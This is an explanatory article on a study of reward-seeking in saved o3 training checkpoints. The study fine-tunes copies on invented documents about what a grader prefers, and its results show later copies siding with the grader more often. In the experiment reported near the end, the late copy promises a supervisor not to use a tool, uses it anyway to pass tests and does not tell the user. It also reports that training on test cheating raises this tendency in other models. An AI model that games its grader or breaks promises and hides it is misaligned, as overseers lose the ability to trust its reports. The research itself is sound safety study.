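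A capable model might not need to discover each shortcut by trial and error. If it generally tends to do whatever it thinks its grader wants, it could act on anything it learns about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this tendency in copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run that included no safety training.

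They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones, and another copy on documents that said the reverse. The first copy would use single quotation marks and the second double if they followed users' preferences, and the reverse if they followed the grader's. The other choices were between loops and list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) and between two styles of error handling.

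Later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Behavior changed little between earlier and later copies when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later copies hadn't simply become more responsive to documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

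None of these choices affected whether the code was correct. In another experiment, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% |
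| Late copy | 87% | 9% |

In one run, the late copy reasoned that the grader ran tests, which would fail if it kept a promise not to use the tool. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. For gpt-oss-120b, the documents about the grader's preference shifted the use of list comprehensions by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

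Højmark and colleagues argue that, with a flawed grader, such a model would pursue what looks correct over what is correct. If it believed its grader judged code by reading it, it might put more effort into the docstring than into the century rule. They didn't test this, since they measured style and honesty, not whether the programs worked. The late copy broke its promise much less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so the same tendency could favor correct code if the model believed its grader would catch the errors.
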